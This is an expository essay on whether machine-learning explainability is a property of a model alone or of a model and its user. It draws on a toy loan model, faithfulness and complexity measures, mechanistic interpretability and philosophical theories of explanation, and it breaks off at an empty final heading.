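# Is explainability a property of a model or of a model and its user?

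## What the question is

In machine learning, explainability is how easily people can find out why a computer system produced a given output, or how the system works in general. The system is usually a *model*, a rule that a program has learned from past cases and that turns the features of a new case into a prediction. If the features are an applicant's income and repayment history, the prediction might be "approve" or "refuse". An *explanation* is information about why the model made that prediction or how it works. The person who receives it is the *user*, who may be an engineer, a bank clerk or the applicant. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, note that the field has no widely accepted definition of explainability and no consensus on how to measure it, even for a "simple" model. Much of the disagreement is over whether anyone can say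 how explainable a model is without knowing who the user will be.

Some models are small enough to read. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call these models self-interpretable because the model is itself the explanation. Their standard examples are the decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, and the regression model, which in its simplest form multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A person can follow a case through either model by hand. A deep neural network has far too many adjustable numbers for that, so a second program has to produce an explanation afterwards, for instance by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Researchers call this a *post-hoc* explanation. Zhang and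 colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs, with a post-hoc tool that marks the pixels that most influenced the diagnosis. A dermatologist can use the marked picture, but a patient may not understand the diagnosis any better after seeing it.

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so unlike a printed decision tree, it can be wrong about the model. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make this a main criticism of post-hoc tools that claim to work on any model. They also show that the line between readable and opaque models is not fixed. A reader can understand a shallow tree at a glance, but as the tree grows, the drawing stops explaining anything to many people, who need another algorithm to search it for them, even though it still shows every branch. The size at which this happens seems to depend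 on the reader.

### A loan model with two features

A hypothetical lender uses a model with two features. The feature x₁ equals 1 if the applicant's income is steady and 0 if not; x₂ equals 1 if the applicant has no arrears (overdue payments on earlier debts) and 0 if they do. The model approves an applicant only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other, so the four combinations are equally common and the model approves one applicant in four. Nobody would call this model a black box, so if people disagree about how to explain it, complexity cannot be the cause.

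The model involves no chance. Any uncertainty about its prediction, written ŷ, lies with people who have not seen the features. *Entropy* measures that uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a person who knows only that one application in four succeeds, it comes to

H(ŷ) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.811 bits,

a little less than a coin toss, because "refuse" is the safer guess.

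Most people who deal with a model know more than that. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, represent what a user already makes of a case by a single value u. They call it the user summary; Zhang and colleagues, who also attach such a value to each case, call it the *user signal*. The signal could be the guess of some rough rule in the user's head, or a feature that the user would notice unaided. Picture a clerk who has seen the applicant's payslips but not the credit file, so that u = x₁, and who knows how income and approvals go together. If the income is unsteady, the clerk knows that the model will refuse, and no uncertainty remains. If it is steady, everything turns on the arrears, and the clerk is back to a coin toss. Each happens half the time. The average of what remains is the *conditional entropy*:

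H(ŷ | u) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits.

Now the clerk receives an explanation e, which reports whether the applicant has arrears. Nothing about the prediction remains uncertain. The explanation has removed 0.5 bits, and this drop is the *conditional mutual information* between explanation and prediction, given the user signal:

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits.

Jung and Nardelli propose this quantity as the measure of what an explanation does for a user. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same difference as a net effect, meaning what one variable contributes to predicting another beyond what a third already supplies. An explanation that only reported the state of the applicant's income would be just as true but would give this clerk 0 bits. For a colleague who had read the credit file but not the payslips, the income explanation would be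 informative and the other would give 0 bits.

The bits are averages over all applicants, and they measure how well the user could have foreseen a prediction. An applicant who has received a refusal letter already knows the prediction and lacks only the reason for it. Jung and Nardelli address this by treating an explanation as something that reduces the "surprise" of a prediction, so that an explained refusal is one she could have expected. That is a sensible but narrow reading of "explanation". They assume that the user can read e and draw the right inference from it, and their formula doesn't measure whether she can then do anything about her loan.

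### Four senses of a good explanation

When people call an explanation good, they may mean that it is true of the model, that the user understands it, that it helps the user decide something, or that the user likes it.

Several frameworks separate at least some of these, under various names. Phillips and colleagues' principle of explanation accuracy requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system reached its output. Their "meaningful" principle requires that the intended recipient understand it, and an explanation can satisfy either one while failing the other. Neither principle concerns whether the decision was right, so a lender can accurately explain a loan refusal that was a mistake. Truth to the model is more commonly called *faithfulness*, or fidelity, and has its own metrics. *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) borrows a further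 distinction, between an explanation's measurable help with a task and the user's subjective acceptance of it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes separate measures for users' understanding, satisfaction and performance, and defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand.

Suppose an applicant has both arrears and an irregular income. The lender tells her, correctly, that the model refuses everyone with arrears and that she has arrears. She understands this explanation and may well appreciate its plainness. She pays off the debt and reapplies, but the model refuses her again because her income is still irregular. The explanation was no use to her in deciding what to fix before reapplying.

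A false explanation can still help the person who receives it. A clerk tells a loan applicant with a steady income and arrears that the model considers only arrears. That is false, but the applicant clears his arrears and gets the loan. Sokol and Flach mention a similar case, the underground map, which misstates distances but which passengers can still use to reach the right station. The clerk's explanation is less reliable than the map, because it would mislead the same applicant if he lost his job.

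An accurate explanation can also mislead its reader, even when the model is this small. A decision tree of the loan model has to put one question at the top, but the choice of question doesn't affect any decision. Sokol and Flach report, from work by Bell and colleagues, that such drawings lead people without technical training to mistake the top question for the most important one. That belief would be false for the loan model, where income and arrears matter equally.

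People may like an explanation even if they learn nothing from it. Suppose the letter reads "your application did not meet the conditions for approval". That is true and easy to understand, but the applicant learns only that she was refused, which she already knew. Such an explanation is called *placebic*. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people find placebic explanations less satisfying than informative ones. Its 189 participants picked the best ages for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security, in ten practice scenarios and then ten test scenarios. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got placebic ones, and a third got real information about the calculator behind the right answers. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but on the test the informed group made significantly smaller errors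 than the placebic group. The informed group also earned significantly more bonus money than the group with no explanations, though its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.07). The study is therefore better evidence that satisfaction ratings miss differences in how useful explanations are than that giving explanations is better than giving none.

Truth to the model, or faithfulness, is the only one of these qualities that a researcher can check without a user, by comparing the explanation with the model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, lists correctness and completeness among the qualities that one can reasonably judge without human participants. The other three depend on a person understanding the explanation, using it to make a decision or liking it. A writer who defines explainability in terms of faithfulness can therefore leave people out of the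 definition, which is hard to do if the definition includes understanding.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that explainability belongs to the model alone. A rule with two conditions is more explainable than a rule with a thousand, and we can tell this without consulting any user. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) gives a careful version of this view. It defines explainability as the potential of information to be used in explaining, and explaining as the separate act of tailoring that information to a specific user. On this view, the loan rule contains the same explanatory information for everyone, and the letters to engineers, clerks and applicants are different uses of it.

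Other writers tie explainability to a model and a type of audience. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define it relative to "a certain audience", for whom the details and reasons should make the model's functioning "clear or easy to understand". They are not wholly consistent, because in the same discussion they say that a model's interpretability comes from its design and suggest that one might measure some gains objectively, for example by counting the parameters that a simplification removes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) takes up the view that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is, and lists roles that could answer that question. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, describe three such roles in industry, the builders, breakers and consumers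 of models, and conclude that interpretability depends on which role a practitioner has.

User types are coarse, however. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based frameworks depict roles as fairly static, even though most acknowledge that one person may have several. It also warns against inferring people's needs from their expertise, since an auditor may want the same case-by-case detail that a developer needs for debugging, without having the developer's training. If types were divided finely enough, each would contain one person, and explainability would belong to a pair of one model and one individual. Jung and Nardelli start from this position, arguing that no single explanation of a prediction serves a large and mixed group equally well. Zhang and colleagues define a model as more explainable to a user when its predictions have lower conditional entropy given that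 user's signal. Hoffman and colleagues, drawing on psychology, come close to the same position. They write that being an explanation is "not a property of statements, it is an interaction", which depends on what the user knows, needs and is trying to do. Most definitions do not account for individual users. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers increasingly recognise how much users differ but still write their definitions around a generic "user" or "human".

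The answer determines what a model builder has to collect. If explainability is a property of the model alone, the builder can achieve it through design, for example by keeping a decision tree shallow. If it is a property of the model and an individual user, the builder also needs information from that user. The method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, requires a user signal for every case in the training data. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that no available method satisfies engineers, operators and the people being judged all at once, and they propose letting users adjust explanations themselves. They also warn that a malicious user could exploit this freedom to steal the model or learn how to game it.

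A bank buying a model wants to know whether the vendor's claim that it is explainable means anything. If explainability is a property of the model, the vendor can measure it once and publish the figure. If it depends on the audience, the vendor also needs to say whose understanding the figure describes. If it varies between individuals, the bank would have to test the product on its own staff, because the same explanation of the same model could score differently with a clerk who reads payslips and a clerk who reads credit files.

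The applicant's stakes are partly legal. Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as laws that require decisions, including automated ones, to come with information about the reasoning behind them. A lender who thinks that explainability belongs to the model could publish the two-condition rule and believe it had explained the decision. An applicant who cannot use what she reads would disagree. Sokol and Flach point out, for example, that it is futile to tell someone she would have got the loan had she been ten years younger, even if that is true of the model. But tailoring the explanation to the applicant can also have drawbacks for her. Schneider and Handali list effort, privacy and fairness among the concerns that personalised explanations raise. She may have to answer questions about herself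 and give sensitive data to a lender that has just turned her down, and she may still get a worse explanation than another applicant with an identical file.

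## Definitions that look only at the model

A lender using a definition that looks only at the model would have no reason to ask applicants about themselves, and applicants with identical files would get identical explanations. Researchers can apply such a definition to a thousand models without recruiting anyone, and compare two systems without worrying that one was tested on more capable people. A system also can't score well just because its explanations please users.

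In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a program that explains a language model's answers by colouring the words that supposedly mattered most. The program colours random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions. Yet the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. A test of people's performance can therefore reward an entirely false explanation, even though such a test is harder to game than a satisfaction survey.

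### Counting the parts

The simplest model-only measures are counts, so anyone who counts correctly will get the same numbers. A *sparse* model uses few features. The *depth* of a decision tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a prediction, and the length of a rule is the number of its conditions. The loan model has two features and a rule with two conditions. Drawn as a tree that tests income and then, if the income is steady, tests arrears, it has depth two.

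Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release, and which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and reports that the two are equally accurate. The short list also leaves less room for typing errors, regardless of who reads the model. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) on a form with 130 entries and about 2% on a form with two.

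Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could misdescribe how the model makes them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data that Rudin discusses, so a second model that uses race could closely match the predictions of one that doesn't use race. A defendant might then read that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, which would be false.

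Rudin argues that fewer parts are better because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. She also writes that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it "useful to someone" or faithful to knowledge of the field, and that there can never be a single definition of interpretability. The number of parts is therefore a property of the model, but it matters because of the limits of the people who read it. If the limit of about seven held for everybody, the definition could include it without mentioning any individual. Explainability would then be relative to human beings in general, which is a much smaller concession than making it relative to one particular user.

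The reader must also understand the features being counted, and people differ more in that. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) contrasts an explanation that mentions a room's temperature with one that mentions the squared sum of its temperature and height. Each mentions one feature. The lender could similarly merge income and arrears into a single feature, "sound applicant", which equals 1 when both conditions hold. The rule would then have one condition instead of two, but the clerk with the payslips could no longer check any of it.

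Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, run into the same difficulty. They treat interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form, comparable to the length of its shortest description. They note that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. But when they rank types of model, they warn that the ranking is subjective, because designers and users decide for themselves what they can interpret. They reserve "explainability" for the link between a model and existing scientific knowledge, and hold that it has no meaning without that knowledge.

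### Testing an explanation against the model

When an explanation is separate from the model, counting its parts cannot show whether it describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg call this accuracy faithfulness and distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that convinces a judge of a false reason for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They hold readable models to the same standard and, unlike Rudin, say that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs testing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up,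 goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation.

One family of tests works by deletion. Suppose an explanation names the features that mattered most to a prediction. A tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Record the prediction and the probability that the model gives it.
2. Remove the named features, keep the others, and run the model again. If the probability falls a long way, the explanation has high *comprehensiveness*.
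3. Put the named features back, remove all the others, and run the model once more. If the probability hardly falls, the named features have high *sufficiency*.
4. Repeat this for many cases and average the results.

A model needs a value for every feature, so a tester "removes" a feature by replacing its value. In the loan model, the tester can do this by averaging over all applicants. Suppose the model approves an applicant with probability 1, and the explanation names only her lack of arrears. If the tester removes the information about arrears but keeps her steady income, the probability falls to ½, because half of applicants with a steady income have no arrears. The feature therefore matters. If the tester keeps only her lack of arrears, the probability is also ½, so that feature isn't the whole reason for the approval.

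The applicant who has both arrears and an irregular income is given her arrears as the explanation. Without the information about arrears, the model still refuses her with certainty, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test. With only that information, the model also refuses her with certainty, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. The first test checks whether the decision depended on the arrears, and the second checks whether the arrears were enough to produce it. She would need to know the result of the first before paying off her debt. Jacovi and Goldberg trace deletion tests to the assumption, which they don't endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. That assumption is false even of this small model, where arrears change the decision only for people with a steady income.

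The choice of replacement also matters. If nine applicants in ten had steady incomes, keeping only the approved woman's lack of arrears would lower her probability of approval to 0.9 instead of ½. The explanation of her approval would look nearly sufficient, even though the model's rule was the same.

Other tests rest on other assumptions, for example that a model reasons similarly about similar cases, or that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The mimic that uses race is a counterexample to the second assumption. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because different tests may capture different aspects of it and their results can vary with the task and the model.

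Once the tester has fixed the cases, the replacement values and the quantity to measure, the result of a test is the same whoever receives the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and want researchers to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". That pass mark, unlike the test result, depends on the explanation's purpose. A 10% error rate that is acceptable for a film recommender might be intolerable in court.

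Perfect faithfulness is also easy to achieve if the explanation doesn't have to be readable. A full printout of a neural network's weights and calculations is completely faithful but, for a large network, useless as an explanation. Faithfulness alone therefore can't define explainability. The definition also needs a limit on how much an explanation may contain, and setting that limit raises the earlier problem of how much a reader can handle.

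### How hard a question is to answer

A computer can spare the reader some of that work by extracting a short answer from a large model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how much computation this takes. They consider models with yes/no features and a yes/no prediction, fix a question about individual predictions, and ask how the work needed to answer it grows with the size of the model in the worst case. If the question belongs to an easier complexity class for one type of model than for another, they count the former type as more interpretable with respect to that question. They call such questions *queries* and study four of them:

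- **Minimum change required:** could changing at most *k* features reverse the prediction? For the applicant with arrears and an irregular income, the answer is no for *k* = 1 and yes for *k* = 2.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** do the values of some *k* or fewer features settle the prediction, whatever the others are? For her, one feature is enough. For an approved applicant it takes two.
- **Check sufficient reason:** does this particular set of values settle the prediction?
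- **Count completions:** if some features are fixed and the rest open, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? With no arrears and an unknown income, one of the two ways does.

The three types of model are decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. The decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but no path tests the same feature twice. The linear models, or perceptrons, compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

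| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

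"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that always runs in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

The ranking of trees and linear models changes with the query. To find a smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a program can sort the features by how strongly each one favours the prediction and check whether the top *k* guarantee it. No comparable shortcut is known for trees, and the hardness result holds even for ordinary decision trees. Counting is easier for trees, because a program can add up the counts branch by branch, while in a linear model the task is as hard as counting all the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding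 a weight limit.

This reversal may matter less in practice than in theory. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes manageable for linear models when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently whatever the weights. They also use a finer scale of difficulty and find some support for the common view that shallow neural networks are more interpretable than deep ones. For example, if a widely held but unproven assumption is true, finding the minimum change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36 when the weights have limited precision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

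This definition still depends implicitly on a user, the person who chooses the query. Barceló and colleagues open with the example of a journal that uses a model to reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author which smallest change would get the paper accepted, which of its features were enough to get it rejected, or how rarely papers that share some feature are accepted. An author who plans to resubmit wants to know the smallest change. Barceló and colleagues concede that their comparisons depend on the queries chosen, and they don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. Their notion also applies to whole classes of models, with no limit on size. The two-condition loan rule, written as a neural network, belongs to the hardest column of the table, even though anyone can answer all four queries about it in their head.

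### Describing the mechanism

A computer can answer all these queries without anyone knowing what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find which internal steps of a neural network produce its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, not the product built around it. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it consists of real things rather than convenient fictions. It must also trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output and be falsifiable.

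On their view, a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their account is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate values. An account that matches only the outputs is *behaviourally faithful*. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ and approves an applicant if the total is 2. The decision tree for the loan model is behaviourally faithful to this network because it makes the same prediction in all four possible cases. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because the network adds the two inputs rather than checking one and then the other.

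Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's criteria for deciding what an internal value represents. Under these criteria, a researcher who claims that a pattern of activity in a larger loan network stands for arrears must first show that the pattern carries information about arrears, for example by training a small program to detect arrears from the pattern. She must then show that erasing this information worsens the network's performance. Finally, she must show that copying the pattern from an applicant with arrears into the network's run on an applicant without them makes the network more likely to treat the second applicant as a debtor. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that without such interventions, researchers can establish only that the pattern and the concept are correlated.

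This test doesn't involve a reader, but it may not single out one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites work that produced two apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that identifies it, and that criteria such as simplicity don't always identify one. The standard of success is also unsettled. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction, a leading formal test of whether a simpler causal model matches a network, gives only a yes-or-no answer. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

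Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider the interpreter when they turn from valid explanations to the best one. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety. This does not change their four conditions for validity.

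Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put the division into a formula. They look for the shortest explanation that stays faithful to within a chosen tolerance, and they split its length, in bits, into two costs:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

Here M is the model, broken down into parts, and I is an interpretation of it. The representation cost, L_rep, is the length of a description of the parts and how they connect, and it depends only on the model. The interpretation cost, L_int, is the difficulty of matching the parts to human concepts, and it varies with the interpreter. Breaking the model down differently improves the explanation only if it reduces the representation cost by at least as much as it increases the interpretation cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new breakdown reduces the representation cost by 40 bits. If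 it adds 10 bits of interpretation cost for an engineer and 60 for a colleague, the total falls by 30 bits for the engineer and rises by 20 for the colleague.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest a way to avoid measuring each interpreter. If researchers choose a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the structures people find easiest to interpret, shortening the description is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But the guarantee holds only if structures that are harder for the interpreter get longer descriptions, so researchers must know something about the interpreter in advance.

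Other formal definitions include the user. Under the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a model is interpretable to a user if translating the input into the user's terms and letting the user reason about it always gives the same result as running the model and translating its output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) assumes a "bounded formal user" who shares a vocabulary with the model and has limited computing power. This user could be a type rather than an individual, but the definition still depends on more than the model.

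### Units of length

Defenders of the model-only view can reply that choosing a unit of measurement doesn't make length subjective. People use the metre because it suits their purposes, but a plank is two metres long whoever measures it. Similarly, people may choose to count features because human memory is limited, but the number of features is still a fact about the model.

The reply answers the complaint that every measure depends on a human choice. Within limits, it even covers the choice of language used to describe a model. If the length of an object's description is the length of the shortest program that produces it, then switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes that length by at most a fixed number of bits, however large the object. For small models, though, that fixed number can exceed the difference between their description lengths, so switching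 languages may still change which model has the shorter description.

The reply does not cover the choice of query. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer, but switching from sufficient reasons to counting reverses the order of trees and linear models. That is more like switching from length to weight. Both are objective, but a buyer can't use either to decide which plank is better without knowing what the plank is for. Interpretation cost is even less like a unit, because it can differ between two people who use the same measure on the same model.

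We can determine a tree's depth, the effect of removing a feature (once the tester has specified the replacement), and whether an internal value causes a certain output without referring to a user. Some comparisons between types of model don't depend on the user either. Decision trees fall into an easier complexity class than neural networks on all four of Barceló and colleagues' queries, so someone who cares only about some mixture of those queries has reason to rank trees above neural networks in general. Trees and linear models have no such general ranking. A lender that must tell each refused applicant the fewest facts that settled the decision has a reason to choose a linear model, while one that must report exactly how many combinations of features lead to approval has a reason to choose a tree.

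## Whether an explanation depends on who asks

A lender choosing between a tree and a linear model has to know which question its explanations will answer. Philosophers of science disagree about how much an explanation depends on the question and the person asking it. Some think the person asking affects only which part of an explanation we give, while others think there is no explanation without a person and a question.

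N. R. Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) gives a useful test case, a death in a car crash. The physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a defect in the brake blocks, and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The four need not disagree about anything, and each could accept the other three explanations. But an expert's interests don't make his explanation true, and the planner would be wrong if the shrubs were knee-high. The dispute is whether there is one explanation, of which each expert gives the part that falls within his profession, or four explanations that answer four different questions.

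### Explaining and proving

*Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (Hempel, 1965) makes the classic case for a concept of explanation that doesn't depend on who receives it. Hempel concedes that explaining something to a person means making them understand it, so the same account may explain a fact to one person but not to another, who finds it unintelligible or sees nothing that needs explaining. Similarly, an argument that satisfies a beginner may not satisfy a mathematician, and a beginner may not follow a sound proof. But mathematicians also have a concept of proof that doesn't depend on the audience, under which an argument either proves a theorem within a given system or doesn't. Hempel wanted a concept of scientific explanation like that.

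Hempel's main proposal, the *deductive-nomological* model, treats an explanation as an argument whose premises include at least one general law and whose conclusion is the fact to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel's papers and the reactions to them shaped the later debate to an extraordinary degree. The lender's rule isn't a law of nature, but it can serve as the general premise in an argument that is valid whoever reads it: the lender's model refuses everyone with arrears, this applicant has arrears, and therefore the lender's model refuses her.

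People often accept an incomplete explanation. Hempel retells a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. It was enough to tell him that the television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. He might have accepted that without knowing how a thermostat works. For Hempel, the account still explains the cold house because of the laws behind it, including any the man didn't know, so what makes an explanation acceptable to someone differs from what makes it correct.

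The applicant with both arrears and an irregular income is a harder case for Hempel. He discusses a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. One argument explains its lengthening by a law about heating, and another by a law about stress. He accepts each as a conclusive explanation of why the rod got longer, though neither explains how much longer. By the same reasoning, her arrears and her income each fully explain the refusal. This seems logically right, but it gives the lender no reason to tell her both, and she needs to know both before she reapplies.

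Hempel could answer that the applicant is asking a different question, namely what would get her approved. He allows that the context of an inquiry settles which aspects of an event we want to explain, since nobody could explain every aspect of the eruption of Vesuvius, including the literature written about it. So even on his view, the asker chooses the conclusion of the argument, but whether the premises support it doesn't depend on her.

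### Looking past the conversation

Sometimes we can also deduce each of two facts from the other, although only one explains the other. We can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the position of the sun, or the height from the shadow's length and the sun's position, but few people would say that the shadow explains the height. Wesley Salmon's remedy was to require that explanations cite causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, quote his view that to explain events is to show how they fit into "the causal network of the world". On this view, the tower's height explains the shadow's length because the tower casts the shadow.

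They also quote Michael Strevens (2008), who thinks that a philosopher should learn to see past the "communicative conventions" of scientists to the explanatory facts. He compares this to an astronomer who studies the distortions of the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly. Strevens would presumably treat the physician's and the planner's habits of speech as similar distortions, since what led to the death is the same whoever describes it.

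Causal realism, the tradition to which Salmon's theory belongs, comes closest in philosophy to a model-only definition of explainability. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* compares five philosophical traditions and finds that the other four are *pragmatic*, meaning that they make explanation depend partly on people and their purposes. Causal realism may still be right, but anyone who calls a model explainable in itself is siding with one contested theory.

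### Why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he thinks that the words of a question seldom settle what it asks. He identifies the question with three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

Pₖ is the *topic*, the fact the questioner wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the *relevance relation*, which specifies what kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, and the answer has to give his motives.

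The relevance relation can change while the topic and the contrast stay the same. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. An applicant who asks why the model refused her rather than approving her may want to know what in her file led to the refusal, and the answer is her arrears. She may instead want to know what the rule is for, and the answer is that the bank wants to limit its losses. On this theory, "because" signals only that the reason given is of the kind requested. Hanson's experts therefore give four explanations of the same topic. The physician's relevance relation picks out processes in the body, while the planner's picks out features of the road.

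Whether a question arises also depends on what people already believe. Van Fraassen writes K for the theory and facts that the questioner and the audience accept. A question arises for them only if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. Suppose an applicant asks why the model refuses everyone from her street and approves everyone else. A clerk who knows that the model approved her neighbour last week will correct the question instead of answering it.

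Van Fraassen illustrates the theory with a story about a tower. A guest complains that its shadow spoils tea on the terrace. His host explains that the shadow is long because the tower is tall, and that he made its height in feet equal to the age Marie Antoinette would have been in 1930, as a tribute to her. A maid later tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the host killed a woman he loved, and that he made it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, at least for someone who asks what the height is for. A causal theorist can reply fairly easily that the host's wish for such a shadow, which came before the tower, caused the tower's height.

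Once people have fixed the question, some answers are still better than others. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with rival answers. He uses the example of a university that admits women at a lower rate than men, only because women tend to apply to departments that admit fewer of their applicants. "Because she applied to history" explains Janet's rejection better than "because she is a woman", since once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. That comparison doesn't depend on the reader's sympathies, although van Fraassen says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in his account of questions.

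### Surprise and understanding

Peter Gärdenfors ties explanation more directly to a person's beliefs. On his account, as Harding and colleagues set it out, a fact needs explaining when it surprises someone, and an explanation is information that would have made it less surprising given what the person believed before learning the fact. In their variant of his example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she has just been in Rome. Her answer works if Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but it works poorly if he knows that it rained in Rome all week or already knew about the trip. Jung and Nardelli's idea that explanations make a prediction less surprising is similar.

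Van Fraassen and Gärdenfors can disagree about the same answer given to the same person. Van Fraassen describes a case in which the topic and its nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and each rival's to below 0.001. He counts this as a good answer because it singles out the topic, but it fails Gärdenfors's standard because it makes the topic slightly more surprising.

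In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein holds that a person explains something by saying or writing words with the intention of making it understandable to someone. On this view, a sentence found on a scrap of paper isn't yet an explanation, because the same sentence might serve as a complaint or a warning. Similarly, a printed decision tree wouldn't be an explanation until somebody used it to make something clear.

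All three theories have trouble distinguishing explanation from other useful talk. Salmon's standard example is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. A listener who knows what the pills do, but not that men can't get pregnant, would find this outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because they made no difference to whether he got pregnant.

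### The blue door

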